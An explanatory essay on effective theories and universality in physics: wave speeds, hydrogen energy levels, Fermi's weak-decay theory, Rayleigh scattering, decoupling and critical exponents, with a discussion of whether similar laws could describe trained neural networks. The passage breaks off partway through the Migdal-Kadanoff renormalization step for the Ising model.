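# Effective theories and universality: predicting large-scale behaviour without knowing the microscopic details, in physics and in neural networks

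## How can large-scale behaviour be predicted without knowing the parts?

An effective theory is accurate over a stated range of scales and sums up everything outside that range in a few measured constants. Physicists use such theories for fluids, magnets and elementary particles. More recently, some researchers have tried to build them for neural networks, the trained systems behind current AI. Waves on deep water are a simple example of how an effective theory works.

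If the water is deeper than about half a wavelength and the waves are not steep, they travel at the speed

v = √(gλ / 2π)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and λ is the wavelength, the distance from one crest to the next. A 10-metre wave therefore moves at about 3.95 metres per second, a runner's pace. No property of the water molecule appears in the formula: not its mass, its shape, or the force with which it clings to its neighbours. Even the density of water is missing. A denser liquid is harder to accelerate, but gravity also pulls it down harder in the same proportion, and the two effects cancel. A deep enough lake of mercury would carry 10-metre waves at the same speed.

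Most of this follows from the units. Suppose the speed depends only on g, λ and the density. Density is the only one of the three whose units include kilograms, so nothing could cancel them, and the speed can't depend on density. The only way to combine g and λ into metres per second is √(gλ). The remaining factor of about 0.4 has to be calculated from the equations of fluid motion. But the argument assumes that nothing else affects the speed, so it must be supported by a reason for ignoring the molecules.

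### From molecules to a fluid

A microscopic description of water gives the position and velocity of every molecule. A macroscopic description gives a few aggregate quantities, such as the density, pressure and velocity of the water at each place. The step from the first to the second is called coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed description with a less detailed one, for example by averaging over small regions.

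A cube of water one micrometre (a millionth of a metre) wide holds about 33 billion molecules. If they moved independently, the number in the cube would vary by chance from its average by roughly six parts in a million, so the average describes the cube very well. The cube is also ten million times narrower than a 10-metre wave, so it is practically a point on the scale of the wave. Averaging works here because a region can be much larger than a molecule and still much smaller than the wave. Scale separation is this large gap between the size (or energy, or time) of the details and that of the phenomenon to be predicted. The gap between the molecule and the 10-metre wave is about eleven powers of ten.

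Kenneth Wilson pointed out in *Problems in Physics with Many Scales of Length* (1979) that events of very different sizes usually have little influence on one another. Two neighbouring water molecules interact in much the same way in the Pacific as in a teapot, and an ocean wave behaves very nearly like a disturbance in a continuous fluid. He thought almost every practical theory in physics succeeds by isolating a limited range of lengths. In *Emergence* (2025), a survey of how large systems come to have properties their parts lack, Ross McKenzie describes the result as a set of levels. Each level has its own objects and laws, and scientists can study it with little reference to the others.

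Some systems have no gap between their large and small scales. In his Nobel lecture, *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena*, Wilson (1982) called hydrodynamics a simple case because the atomic fluctuations average out. A turbulent atmosphere is harder, even though the fluid equations have already averaged out the molecules, because it contains eddies of all sizes. Eddies thousands of miles across break up into successively smaller ones, until viscosity damps the motion at about a millimetre. A simulation covering all those sizes would need around 10²⁵ grid points, which Wilson judged beyond any conceivable computer.

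### What the parts still contribute

The molecules have not vanished from the theory of waves. They enter through constants. The simple formula above treats gravity as the only force that flattens the surface, but surface tension, the tendency of a liquid's surface to shrink, flattens it too. *Capillary Waves*, a section of a physics text, gives the speed in deep water with both forces included:

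v = √(gλ/2π + 2πT/ρλ)

Here ρ is the density and T the surface tension, about 0.07 newtons per metre for water in contact with air. The second term matters more as the wave gets shorter. For a 10-metre wave it raises the speed by little more than one part in a million, and for a 10-centimetre wave by 1.4 per cent. At a wavelength of about 2 centimetres the two terms are equal, and the speed is at its minimum of roughly 0.2 metres per second. Surface tension dominates for shorter ripples, and the gravity formula gives only about half the true speed of a 1-centimetre ripple.

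The gravity formula stops being valid for waves shorter than a few centimetres, a scale called its cut-off. The fuller formula gives this cut-off and shows that, above it, a wave ten times longer has a relative error a hundred times smaller. Physicists have turned this sort of estimate into a systematic method, an expansion in a ratio of scales.

Viscosity, the internal friction of a liquid, is a third constant. It hardly changes the speed of a long wave, but it makes the wave die away. For some purposes, we can ignore it. The LibreTexts textbook section *Water* studies waves in an idealised liquid that keeps only the density, surface tension and near-incompressibility of real water. It calls this liquid "dry water", following the physicist Richard Feynman.

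The properties of the molecules determine all of these constants. Alcohol molecules attract one another differently from water molecules, and alcohol has a different density, surface tension and viscosity. A physicist who switches from water to alcohol can use the same formula with new numbers. Those numbers can be measured in a laboratory, so nobody has to derive them from the forces between molecules, which is hard. People who say that "the details don't matter" usually mean that the form of the law doesn't depend on them, even though its constants do.

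Such a claim is compatible with the view that everything consists of particles obeying a few basic laws. *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories* (Castellani, 2000) recounts that in 1972 the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything can be reduced to simple fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. As Castellani describes, physicists still disagree about whether there is a final theory or an endless series of effective ones, but predicting the speed of a wave doesn't require settling that dispute.

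### Robust to what?

The statement that a law does not depend on the parts can mean two things, and they need separate evidence.

"Without knowing the parts" can mean that the large-scale law does not depend on the exact state of the parts. If a tank is filled twice from the same tap, the molecules will have different positions and velocities each time, but waves will travel at the same speed. It can also mean that the large-scale law does not depend on the laws governing the parts, so it would still hold if the tank contained a different kind of molecule.

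The boiling point of a liquid is robust to the state of its molecules but not to the laws they follow. Pure water boils at 100 °C at sea level wherever its molecules happen to be, but alcohol boils at 78 °C, and nobody could work that out from measurements on water. The speed of long waves is robust to both state and laws, which is why one formula works for water, alcohol and mercury.

Goldenfeld and Kadanoff (1999), in *Simple Lessons from Complexity*, describe an artificial fluid that shows how little large-scale behaviour can depend on the microscopic laws. Its particles live on a hexagonal grid inside a computer, and each moves in one of six directions. At every tick, each particle moves one step in its direction. Then, wherever the momenta of the particles at a grid point add up to zero, all of those particles turn by sixty degrees. Real molecules don't move this way, but after thousands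 of particles have taken thousands of steps, the pattern of motion, smoothed by a little averaging, is that of a fluid.

It works because the invented rules share three features with real molecules. Particles affect only their immediate neighbours. Collisions never create or destroy particles or momentum. And the fluid as a whole has no preferred direction. Change the rules in a way that breaks one of these and the usual fluid equations no longer follow. Robustness to laws is therefore always robustness within some class of laws, and much of the work lies in finding out what defines the class. (Near certain phase transitions fluids and magnets belong to one class, and there even some of the numbers agree.)

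Physics often has both kinds of robustness, and Goldenfeld and Kadanoff doubted that it could exist as a science without them. If large-scale results depended sensitively on the microscopic model, an engineer would have to model a bulldozer's quarks to model the bulldozer. They attributed this robustness to a convenient separation of scales in nature, and warned that biological and economic systems might not have it. Neural networks are a newer case, and we can't assume that they resemble water in this respect.

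### Neural networks in outline

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, here called weights. Large networks already had more than 100 billion of them in 2021. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, which applies methods from physics to neural networks, Roberts and Yaida (2021) write the function as f(x; θ), where x is the input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, and θ is the full list of weights. The network consists of simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers, with each layer feeding the next. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the signals it receives, compares the sum with a threshold, and passes a signal on. The number of neurons in a layer is the network's width, and the number of layers is its depth.

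Nobody writes the weights by hand. The programmer starts from random values and then trains the network on data, that is, on many examples of inputs with the desired outputs. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, averaged over examples. For a network that predicts text, the loss is high when the word that actually came next had received a low probability. At each step of training, an algorithm works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

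new θ = old θ − (step size) × (slope of the loss with respect to θ)

After many such steps, the weights settle at values that Roberts and Yaida call θ*. These depend on the training data, the algorithm, and the random starting point. The random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, come from a random-number generator, and a number called the seed determines its output. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights.

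Some of that difference has no effect on what the network does. Swapping two units in the same layer, together with all their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves the function exactly the same. A toy network with three inner layers of five units each has 1,728,000 equivalent arrangements of this kind. The rest of the difference may or may not affect what the network does.

Developers judge a trained network on test inputs that were not in its training data. If the network was trained on photographs of roads in daylight, the test inputs might be new daylight photographs of similar roads, or photographs of the same roads at night in snow. A low loss on inputs that resemble the training data, such as the daylight photographs, is fairly direct evidence about other inputs like them. It is much weaker evidence about the night photographs, because training never corrected the network's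 answers on such inputs, and two networks that agree on daylight photographs could differ on night ones. A law about networks therefore has to specify which inputs it covers, much as the wave formula applies to a specified range of wavelengths.

### The same two questions for networks

The microscopic description of a network is the full list of its weights and the rules for computing an output from them. A macroscopic description might consist of the average loss, or the share of requests that a chatbot refuses. Engineers and physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics on steam engines well before they could show that steam consists of molecules. For networks, the order is reversed. Roberts and Yaida point out that the microscopic laws are known completely, because people built them in. We still lack an account of why training produces one function and not another.

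For a neural network, a law is robust to state if it would still hold for a different set of weights from the same training recipe. In Roberts and Yaida's terms, a fixed learning algorithm and fixed training data give a probability distribution over trained functions, with one function for each draw of the random choices. If a feature of behaviour is nearly the same across that whole distribution, the particular weights do not matter for it.

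For a neural network, robustness to laws means that the same regularity would hold under a different architecture (the plan by which units connect), learning algorithm or data. Changing any of these alters the distribution itself, so a feature that never varies between seeds could still change a great deal when the developer changes the data, as the boiling point does when alcohol replaces water.

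The comparison between neural networks and water holds only if the claim about networks is limited to weights that training actually produces. Those weights are finely tuned, and Roberts and Yaida say that without the particular tunings the network produces nothing useful. Scrambling them at random therefore breaks the network, whereas stirring a tank of water does no harm. But the claim about water is also limited, to the arrangements of molecules that actually arise in a tank at rest. If all the molecules happened to move upwards at once, the wave formula would not apply. Experiments have to settle whether the weights that training produces are alike in the ways that matter.

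*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) proposes a "learning mechanics" modelled on the branches of physics that deal with summary statistics instead of the motion of every particle. It reports that universal behaviour is emerging across deep learning systems, and it compares gradients, the slopes that drive training, to the fields that carry forces in physics. The analogy with physics is a reason to look for effective theories of networks, but it does not show that networks have scale separation or anything that does the same job.

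A behaviour-level law is a regularity in what trained networks do that makes no reference to their particular weights. Such laws matter in practice because they could let people predict a network's behaviour without inspecting it. If a law were robust to state, a developer who had tested one model could retrain it with a new seed and rely on the old results for whatever the law covered. If it were also robust to the recipe, people could make predictions about a model before anyone had built it, perhaps after measuring a few constants on smaller ones. With neither kind of robustness, test results would apply only to the weights that produced them, and people would have to examine each new model from scratch.

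## Why do short-distance details drop out of long-distance physics?

Many corrections in atomic and particle physics shrink as a ratio of scales shrinks, just as surface tension has less effect on longer water waves. Physicists calculate these corrections with effective field theory, a form of quantum theory in which they expand each result in powers of a small ratio, usually the energy of the process divided by the cut-off. The hydrogen atom shows how such a ratio arises.

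### The proton inside the hydrogen atom

A hydrogen atom consists of one electron bound to one proton. The proton is itself a complicated bundle of quarks and gluons, yet students of quantum mechanics work out the energy levels of hydrogen without knowing anything about them. They treat the proton as a heavy point with charge +1 and write the electron's energy as

energy = p²/2m − α/r

where p is the electron's momentum, m its mass, r its distance from the proton, and α, about 1/137, the strength of the electric force. (The formula uses units in which the speed of light and Planck's constant both equal one.)

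The real proton has a radius of about 0.84 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, while the atom's is about 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ metres. Outside the proton, the electric force is the same as that of a point charge, so the proton's size matters only when the electron is inside it. The chance of finding the electron there is roughly the ratio of the two volumes, (proton radius / atomic radius)³. The electrical energy inside is larger than its typical value in the atom by a factor of roughly (atomic radius / proton radius). Multiplying the two gives a relative shift in the energy levels of order

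(proton radius / atomic radius)² ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

For the lowest level, a full calculation gives 4/3 times this estimate. The estimate uses only one fact about the proton's interior, its size. How the charge is arranged within that radius matters only at higher powers of the same ratio.

Manohar (2018), in *Introduction to Effective Field Theories*, lists the other corrections. The proton's recoil changes the energy levels by about 1/1836, the ratio of the electron's mass to the proton's, and relativity changes them by about α², or 5 × 10⁻⁵. The 21-centimetre radio line of hydrogen depends on the proton's magnetism. A calculation accurate to 10⁻¹³ electronvolts, compared with a binding energy of 13.6 electronvolts, must also include the weak nuclear force. Each correction adds at most a few numbers, which experimenters can measure at low energy. Which corrections matter most depends on the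 quantity being calculated. The weak force hardly affects the energy levels, but it is the main reason that atoms respond slightly differently from their mirror images, because the electric and strong forces act the same way on both.

### The recipe

To build an effective field theory, physicists first choose its degrees of freedom, the particles or fields that the process they are studying has enough energy to produce. For very low-energy light, these are only photons. They then write down every interaction among these particles or fields that the symmetries allow. A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of physics the same, such as rotating the whole laboratory.

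Leaving out an interaction that the symmetries allow would amount to a guess about the short-distance physics. *Effective Field Theory* (Pich, 1998) justifies including every allowed interaction with a theorem: the most general theory with the assumed symmetries gives the most general scattering results compatible with those symmetries and a few basic requirements, such as that probabilities add up to one and that distant experiments don't affect each other.

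The resulting list of interactions is infinite, and power counting makes it usable. With the speed of light and Planck's constant equal to one, a length is the inverse of an energy, and every quantity has units of some power of energy, called its dimension. The Lagrangian, the formula that contains all the interactions of a theory, has dimension four. If the fields in a term have dimension D, the constant in front must supply the missing 4 − D powers. When the short-distance physics has a single energy scale Λ, that constant is a pure number divided by Λ to the power D − 4:

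Lagrangian = L₄ + L₅/Λ + L₆/Λ² + L₇/Λ³ + …

L₄ contains the terms up to dimension four, L₅ the terms of dimension five, and so on. In a process with energy E, a term of dimension D contributes an amount of order (E/Λ)^(D−4).

Suppose E is a hundredth of Λ. Terms of dimension five then matter at the level of one per cent, terms of dimension six at one part in ten thousand, and terms of dimension seven at one part in a million. For a relative accuracy ε, Pich's rule is to keep terms up to about

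D = 4 + log(1/ε) / log(Λ/E)

Only finitely many terms matter at a given accuracy, so the theory needs finitely many constants. Experimenters fix these constants with a few measurements, and everything else the theory gives at that accuracy is a prediction. The error is about the size of the first omitted term, and physicists can reduce it by adding that term and measuring its constants.

Some useful approximations lack this property. Manohar contrasts effective theories with the simple quark model, which describes the properties of protons and similar particles to within about 25 per cent. The model isn't the first term of an expansion, so it can't be improved by adding further terms.

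The error estimate assumes that the pure numbers in front of the terms are not far from one. A symmetry of the short-distance physics can make one of these numbers zero, which makes the correction smaller than estimated. If there are several short-distance scales, the one closest to the energy of the process usually matters most.

### Fermi's theory of weak decay

In 1933 Enrico Fermi proposed a theory of how a neutron decays into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino (a very light, uncharged particle). In his theory the four particles meet at a single point, and one constant sets the strength of the interaction. The same idea describes how the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, decays into an electron, a neutrino and an antineutrino. Physicists now know that both decays involve a W boson, a particle about 86 times as heavy as the proton, which exists only for an instant during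 the decay.

In the full theory, the exchange of a W contributes a factor called its propagator:

1/(q² − M²)

M is the mass of the W, 80.4 GeV (a GeV is a billion electronvolts, and a proton has a mass of just under one GeV). The symbol q stands for the energy and momentum that the W carries. When q is much smaller than M, the propagator is a geometric series:

1/(q² − M²) = −(1/M²) × (1 + q²/M² + q⁴/M⁴ + …)

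The leading term, −1/M², doesn't depend on q. At low energy, then, all that remains of the W is a constant. Combined with g, the strength with which the W couples to other particles, it gives Fermi's constant G_F:

G_F/√2 = g²/8M²

An interaction that is equally strong for every q is an interaction at a single point, which is what Fermi assumed. Burgess, in *Introduction to Effective Field Theory*, explains this with the uncertainty principle. The decay doesn't have enough energy to produce a real W, so a temporary one can last only a time of about 1/M. In that time light travels only 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, hundreds of times less than the smallest distance that the particles in a muon decay can resolve.

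The series also gives the error. In muon decay q can't exceed the muon's mass, 0.106 GeV, so relative to the leading term the next one is at most

(0.106 / 80.4)² ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁶

An experiment accurate to one part in a hundred thousand could not tell whether the W was there.

Physicists used Fermi's theory for decades without knowing M, because they could measure G_F directly. If we ignore the electron's small mass, the theory gives the muon's decay rate as

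rate = G_F² m⁵ / 192π³

where m is the muon's mass. The measured lifetime of 2.197 microseconds then gives a G_F of about 1.166 × 10⁻⁵ per GeV². With that constant fixed, the theory must also be right about other decays. The tau, a still heavier relative of the electron, has about 17 times the muon's mass, and its rate of decay into an electron, a neutrino and an antineutrino should be larger by the fifth power of that ratio. Using the measured lifetimes of the two particles, Pich found that 17.77 per cent of taus should decay in this way. The experimental figure at the time was 17.786 per cent, with an uncertainty of 0.072. The neglected term is at most about five parts in ten thousand for the tau, well below the experimental uncertainty.

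Fermi's interaction has dimension six, so its effects shrink as the square of the energy. Physicists call such terms irrelevant because they fade at low energies and long distances. But an irrelevant term can still be the sole cause of something we observe, as Fermi's interaction is of muon decay. Pich points out, however, that if the W and its neutral partner, the Z boson, had masses of 10¹⁶ GeV, nobody would have seen any sign of the weak force.

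Physicists can also use the neglected term to learn about the heavy particles. Manohar recounts that they determined the mass of the Z by measuring how a small left–right asymmetry in electron scattering changed with energy. This gave them the size of the q²/M² term, and so the scale at which they had to replace the effective theory.

### Why the sky is blue

Physicists can check the approximation for weak decay against the full theory. For light scattering from atoms, the recipe gives the main result without any theory of the atom's interior.

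Take a neutral atom and light whose photons have too little energy to excite it. Electromagnetism has a symmetry called gauge invariance, which allows many different sets of potentials to describe the same electric and magnetic fields. Since the atom has no net charge, this symmetry requires the light to act on it through the fields themselves. One photon arrives and another leaves, so the interaction must contain two factors of the field. The simplest combinations that don't single out a direction, or distinguish left from right, are the squares of the electric field E and the magnetic field B:

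interaction = a³ × (c₁E² + c₂B²) × (density of atoms)

The numbers c₁ and c₂ have no units, so the other factors require a constant with units of volume. The natural choice is a³, where a is the size of the atom.

Each field is a rate of change of a potential, so it brings in one power of the light's frequency ω. The scattering amplitude, the quantity whose square gives the probability, is therefore proportional to a³ω². The cross-section σ, the effective area that the atom presents to the light, is proportional to the square of the amplitude:

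σ ∝ a⁶ω⁴

The units agree, because in this system a frequency is an inverse length, which makes a⁶ω⁴ an area.

Blue light with a wavelength of 450 nanometres has 1.44 times the frequency of red light at 650 nanometres, so air scatters it about 4.4 times as strongly (650/450)⁴. Manohar takes the frequency of blue light to be twice that of red, which gives a ratio of 16. When we look at the sky away from the Sun, we see scattered light, in which blue predominates.

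This law is robust in the stronger of the two senses that applied to water waves. Helium and argon differ in the number and arrangement of their electrons, but both obey the fourth-power law, each with its own constants. The same two terms also describe a charm quark bound to its antiparticle inside an atomic nucleus, with gluons in place of photons. Manohar uses them to estimate that the nucleus binds the pair with an energy of about 5 million electronvolts.

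Such estimates must take symmetries into account. At low energies two photons can scatter off each other, and gauge invariance makes the cross-section grow as ω⁶, where ω is the photon energy. An estimate that ignored gauge invariance would have the cross-section fall as 1/ω². For photons of one electronvolt, the two results differ by a factor of more than 10⁴⁵. When gauge invariance is included, Manohar's estimate from units alone comes within about 50 per cent of the exact result.

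The fourth-power law has a cut-off too. Kaplan, in *Five lectures on effective field theory*, compares three of an atom's energy scales: the energy needed to excite it, the inverse of its size, and its mass. For hydrogen these are about 10, a few thousand, and nearly a billion electronvolts. As photon energy rises, it reaches the excitation energy first, so the corrections to the law depend on the photon energy divided by the excitation energy. A blue photon carries less than 3 electronvolts. Kaplan expects the law to work fairly well for blue light but not very far into the ultraviolet, where photons begin to excite the atoms.

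### The decoupling theorem

These examples leave out the particles that, in quantum theory, can appear briefly during a process and vanish again. A calculation must add up their effects over all momenta, including those far above the cut-off, where the ratio E/Λ is no longer small. Every neglected term might then matter as much as the leading one. In an example Pich works through, a simple estimate of this kind gives a particle a mass correction as large as the mass itself, however high the cut-off.

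The high-momentum part of the sum acts over very short distances, so at low energy it looks like a set of interactions at a point. The recipe already includes every such interaction that the symmetries allow, so the high-momentum part can change only their constants, which experiment fixes anyway. With a suitable method of calculation, the remainder obeys the same power counting as before.

In 1975 Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved a general result of this kind, the decoupling theorem. It applies to a theory with light particles and heavy particles of mass M, when the light particles interact at energies E far below M. The heavy particles shift the masses, interaction strengths and field normalisations in the theory that contains only the light particles. Any other effect they have shrinks as a power of E/M.

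The theorem requires both the full theory and the theory of the light particles to be renormalizable, meaning that a finite number of constants can absorb all the infinities in the calculations. It also requires interaction strengths to stay fixed as M grows. That condition can fail when a broken symmetry gives the particles their masses, and *Low-Energy Manifestations of Heavy Particles* (1978) argued that decoupling is then incomplete.

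Burgess has a model with one light and one heavy particle that shows why the second condition matters. In it, two slow light particles scatter with the amplitude

−g + 3k²/M² + 4k²m²/M⁴ + …

where g is the strength of their direct interaction, m is the light mass, and k, which also has units of mass, is the strength of their coupling to the heavy particle. If k stays fixed while M grows, the heavy particle's contribution disappears. If k grows in proportion to M, the second term keeps its size, and anyone who drops the heavy particle has to change g to make up for it.

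In electrodynamics, for example, the strength of the electric force varies slowly with energy, because charged particles that appear briefly around a charge partly screen it. Manohar calculates how much a single type of charged particle, with mass m, contributes to this variation. It makes its full contribution at energies far above m, but at an energy E far below m the contribution falls to (1/5)(E/m)² of that, which is 0.2 per cent when E is a tenth of m.

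The shifts in the constants, by contrast, need not be small. Physicists dispute whether one of them, in the mass of the Higgs boson, needs a special explanation. But the shifts don't affect predictions as long as the constants are measured at low energies. Manohar considers the alternative of fixing the strength of the strong force at an energy above the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle, and calculating the proton's mass from there. The result would vary as the 2/27 power of the top quark's mass, so doubling that mass would make protons, and therefore steel, about 5 per cent heavier. Bridge engineers can ignore this effect because they use the measured density of steel.

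Because of decoupling, two theories with the same light particles and symmetries but different heavy particles make the same low-energy predictions once measurements have fixed the constants, apart from corrections of known order.

Skiba (2010), in *TASI Lectures on Effective Field Theory and Precision Electroweak Measurements*, describes a historical test of decoupling. Julian Schwinger calculated a small correction to the electron's magnetism from the effects of photons alone, before anyone understood the weak force. His result agreed with experiment to within a few per cent. Without decoupling, the W and Z bosons would have contributed about as much as the photon, and his result would have been badly wrong. Physicists now know the electron's magnetism to more than ten digits, and their calculations still match it without any input from quantum gravity or other physics at very high energies.

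### Where Fermi's theory breaks down

An effective theory can also indicate where it must fail. Fermi's constant has units of one over energy squared, so G_F E² is a pure number that measures how strong the weak interaction is at energy E. It reaches one at

E = 1/√G_F ≈ 290 GeV

and beyond that energy, as Kaplan notes, the expansion of the propagator is no longer justified.

At a somewhat higher energy the theory predicts something impossible. Suppose a muon neutrino hits an electron, and the two turn into a muon and an electron neutrino. Let E be their total energy, measured in the frame where their momenta cancel. Fermi's theory makes the cross-section proportional to G_F², and the units then require a factor of E². For electrons with the spin direction on which the weak force acts, the formula at high energy is

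σ = 2G_F²E²/π

But quantum mechanics limits the cross-section. In Fermi's theory the particles interact at a point, and this collision takes place entirely in a state of zero total angular momentum. The probability that a pair in that state changes into another pair can't exceed one, which means that σ can't exceed 4π/E². The limit falls as the energy rises, while Fermi's cross-section grows. They meet at

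E = √(√2 π/G_F) ≈ 620 GeV

Above 620 GeV, the leading term of Fermi's theory gives the reaction a probability greater than one. So new physics must appear at or below that energy, although the calculation doesn't determine what it is.

The theory fails at a much lower energy, when q approaches the W's mass of 80 GeV. At higher q, the full propagator shrinks, which keeps the cross-section from growing without limit. The 620 GeV at which the theory predicts impossible probabilities is only an upper limit on its range, because G_F depends only on the ratio g/M. A very heavy W with a strong coupling would produce the same low-energy decays as a lighter W with a weak one, and the actual coupling is fairly weak, with g about 0.65. Skiba makes a related point about Λ, whose value depends on how one divides the numerical factors between it and the constants. The energy at which the theory breaks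 down doesn't depend on that choice, and experimenters can estimate it by measuring how scattering changes with energy.

A theory that contains only terms up to dimension four may give no useful indication of the energy at which it becomes inaccurate. The quantum theory of electrons and photons is an example. Pich attributes its success in describing low-energy collisions between electrons and positrons to the large mass of the Z boson, which suppresses the leading correction by E²/M_Z². Nobody could have calculated that mass from the theory's two constants, the charge and mass of the electron.

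## Why do fluids and magnets follow the same laws near their critical points?

The methods described so far need a gap between the scale of the details and the scale of the phenomenon, and at some phase transitions that gap disappears. Even so, substances with very different molecules obey the same laws at these transitions, and some of the numbers in those laws are the same.

As water heats up in a sealed flask that holds both liquid and vapour, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser. At 374 °C and about 218 times atmospheric pressure, the two densities become equal, and liquid and vapour are no longer distinct. This is water's critical point. Carbon dioxide has its critical point at 31 °C and xenon at 17 °C. Similarly, a magnet's magnetization, which measures the net alignment of its atoms, shrinks as the magnet warms and vanishes at a critical temperature, 770 °C for iron.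 Critical temperatures differ between substances because they depend on how strongly the atoms or molecules interact.

The way in which the difference between liquid and vapour disappears varies much less. Just below the critical temperature T_c,

density difference ∝ (T_c − T)^β

and β is about 0.33 for water, carbon dioxide and xenon alike. In a uniaxial magnet, whose atoms can point only up or down along one axis, the magnetization vanishes with the same power. The number β is a critical exponent, the power with which a quantity vanishes or diverges as a system nears a continuous phase transition. If the temperature moves eight times closer to T_c, the density difference in any of these fluids roughly halves, and so does the magnetization of the magnet.

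Johannes van der Waals's theory of fluids (1873) and Pierre Weiss's theory of magnets (1907) partly explained the agreement long before physicists had the right exponent. Both theories treat each molecule or atom as if it responded to the average of all the others. Both give β = 1/2, so they account for fluids and magnets sharing an exponent but get its value wrong. They leave out fluctuations around the average.

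### Why averaging over small regions stops working

A patch of fluid that happens to be denser than average makes its surroundings slightly denser too. The correlation length, ξ, is the distance over which this influence extends. In water at room temperature it is about the size of a molecule. Near a critical point it grows as

ξ = ξ₀ / |t|^ν

where t = (T − T_c)/T_c is the relative distance from the critical temperature, ξ₀ is a length of molecular size, and ν is another critical exponent, about 0.63 for ordinary fluids. If ξ₀ is 0.2 nanometres, then at one part in a million from the critical temperature ξ is about 1.2 micrometres. A cube of water one micrometre wide served well for averaging in the theory of waves, because fluctuations in different parts of the cube cancelled. Near the critical point, a cube of that size can lie inside a single fluctuation.

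A larger cube also fails once the fluid is close enough to the critical point, because ξ becomes infinite there. Each large dense patch contains smaller patches of higher and lower density, which contain smaller ones still, down to the size of molecules. The patches about as wide as a wavelength of light scatter it so strongly that a clear fluid turns milky. At the critical point, the correlation between two places a distance r apart falls off as 1/r^(1+η) in three dimensions, where η is a third exponent. A pure power of r has no characteristic length, so there is no natural size of region to average over.

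In 1966 Leo Kadanoff proposed averaging in many small steps. He grouped the atoms of a model magnet into blocks, treated each block as a single new atom, and repeated the step, as *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (2022) describes. If the process converges, the large-scale behaviour depends on the limit. In 1971 Wilson made this into a general method, the renormalization group, which repeatedly coarse-grains and rescales a system and tracks how its parameters change. A fixed point is a set of parameters that the procedure leaves unchanged.

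In 1970, many physicists doubted that critical systems look the same at every scale. *Conformal bootstrap* (Rychkov, 2025) quotes an exchange from a conference in Kyiv that year, where the young Soviet physicist Alexander Polyakov connected the idea with critical phenomena. The Nobel laureate C. N. Yang replied that he knew of no mathematical reason or physical insight that led conclusively to it, and T. T. Wu added that some experiments and theoretical arguments went against it.

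### Adding random numbers

The central limit theorem is a simple example of the method. Suppose we draw two independent numbers from the same probability distribution, add them, and divide the sum by √2. The result has a new distribution, and we can repeat the step with that one. Adding is the coarse-graining, because it turns two numbers into one. Dividing by √2 is the rescaling, which keeps the spread the same so that we can compare one round with the next.

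A distribution has a series of numbers called cumulants that describe its shape. The first is the mean, and the second is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth how heavy its tails are compared with those of a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. When we add independent numbers, their cumulants add, so the sum of two has twice the cumulants of one. Dividing by √2 then divides the nth cumulant by (√2)ⁿ. Each round therefore multiplies it by

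2 / (√2)ⁿ = 2^(1 − n/2)

The mean grows by a factor of √2, the variance stays as it was, the third cumulant shrinks by a factor of √2, and the fourth halves. Higher cumulants shrink faster still. A change to a system is relevant if it grows under repeated coarse-graining, marginal if it stays the same and irrelevant if it shrinks. Here a change in the mean is relevant, a change in the variance is marginal, and everything else about the shape is irrelevant. (Fermi's interaction, which fades at low energy, is irrelevant in the same sense.)

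A normal distribution with mean zero is a fixed point, because all its cumulants after the second are zero. Other distributions approach it, even ones that look nothing like it or each other. One example is a coin toss that gives +1 or −1. Another is a set of random waiting times, such as those between radioactive decays, shifted to have mean zero and scaled to have variance one. The coin has a third cumulant of 0 and a fourth of −2, while the waiting times have 2 and 6. After ten rounds, each result combines 1,024 of the original numbers. The coin's fourth cumulant is then −0.002, and the waiting times have a third cumulant of 0.06 and a fourth of 0.006, so both distributions are close to the same bell curve. The theorem also gives the size of the error. Lopsidedness is the slowest difference to disappear, and it shrinks as one over the square root of the number of terms.

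A mean of 0.01, by contrast, grows to 0.32 after ten rounds and to about 10 after twenty. Reaching the fixed point requires setting the mean to exactly zero, much as an experimenter has to set a fluid to its critical temperature.

The theorem assumes a finite variance, but the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, has an infinite one. Adding two numbers drawn from it doubles the spread, so after we divide by √2 the spread is still larger than before, and it grows in every round. If we divide by 2 instead, the Cauchy distribution is a fixed point, so the average of a thousand such numbers varies as widely as a single one. Other distributions with an infinite variance can flow to the Cauchy distribution or to similar heavy-tailed ones, each with its own rescaling factor.

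The theorem also assumes independence. It still holds when neighbours are weakly dependent, so it works for a magnet well above its critical temperature, where distant atoms hardly affect each other. (It also underlies the theory of very wide neural networks.) The typical total magnetization of a three-dimensional block of width L then grows as L^1.5, the square root of the number of atoms. In a uniaxial magnet at the critical point, where atoms across the whole block tend to point the same way, it grows as L^2.48. Doubling the width then requires a rescaling factor of about 5.6 instead of 2.8, and the system flows to a fixed point that is not a normal distribution. Finding the fixed point's properties requires a model of how the atoms interact.

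### A magnet on a grid

The Ising model is a simplified magnet. Each site of a square grid holds a spin, s, which is either +1 (up) or −1 (down). The probability of any arrangement of spins is proportional to

exp(K × sum of s₁s₂ over all neighbouring pairs)

so arrangements in which neighbours agree are more likely. K is the strength of the interaction divided by the temperature. At K = 0 the spins ignore one another, and at large K, when the magnet is cold, nearly all of them point the same way. Lars Onsager solved this two-dimensional model exactly in 1944. Its critical point is at K = 0.4407, and the exponent ν is exactly 1.

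Alexander Migdal and Kadanoff devised a rule that gives approximate answers with little calculation. The aim is to remove some spins and describe the rest by an Ising model on a grid with twice the spacing. The rule first deletes the bonds that would complicate this removal and doubles the strength of the remaining bonds to compensate. Two neighbouring surviving spins, s₁ and s₃, are then connected only through a single spin s₂ between them, by two bonds of strength 2K.

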